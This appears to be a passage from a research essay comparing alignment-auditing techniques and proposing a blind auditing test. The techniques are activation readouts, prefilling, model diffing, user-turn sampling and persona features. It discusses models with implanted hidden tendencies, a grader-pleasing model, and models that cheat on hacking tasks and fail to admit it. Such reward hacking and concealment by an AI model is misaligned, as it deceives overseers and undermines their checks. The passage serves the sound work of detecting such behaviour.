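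Readouts are better for describing what a model is processing than for explaining its decisions. This result should also carry over to dispositions that nobody implanted, since researchers have seen it both in fine-tuned models with artificial rules and in ordinary models with natural habits.

Prefilling should still reveal knowledge that a model withholds, as it did for Rager and colleagues with DeepSeek-R1, a released model. It may not work for tendencies that the model has never described, because it cannot extract a description that doesn't exist. AISI's models often failed to acknowledge cheating, though as far as anyone knows they weren't trained against confessing. For these tendencies, auditors will do better to change one condition at a time and watch what the model does, which is also how the experiments on Gemma established their correct answers.

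The strong results from model diffing depend heavily on implanting, because they require a clean reference model and training narrow enough to dominate the difference between the two models. The successes with the grader-pleasing model have a related weakness, because invented documents had given that model a description of its own behaviour. User-turn sampling probably found Contextual Optimism so easily because many of the users in the training conversations were Anthropic staff. If a model picked up a preference from scattered web pages, there might be no such group of users for it to imitate.

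Persona features are an intermediate case. In the studies of emergent misalignment, researchers implanted only the bad advice in a narrow domain, and the features behind the wider persona came from ordinary pretraining. Those features could plausibly help researchers find a bad persona that a model acquires by accident, although the researchers in these studies needed an earlier version of the model to identify them.

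Researchers could test the findings directly on tendencies that nobody implanted but that behavioural audits have already confirmed. For example, an organiser could give a released model that cheats on hacking tasks to two auditing teams that don't know about the cheating. Both teams could send the same number of prompts, but only one would have access to the model's activations. The known tendency would replace the implanted one as the correct answer. If a team reported something else, the organiser could check it with new experiments instead of counting it as a mistake.
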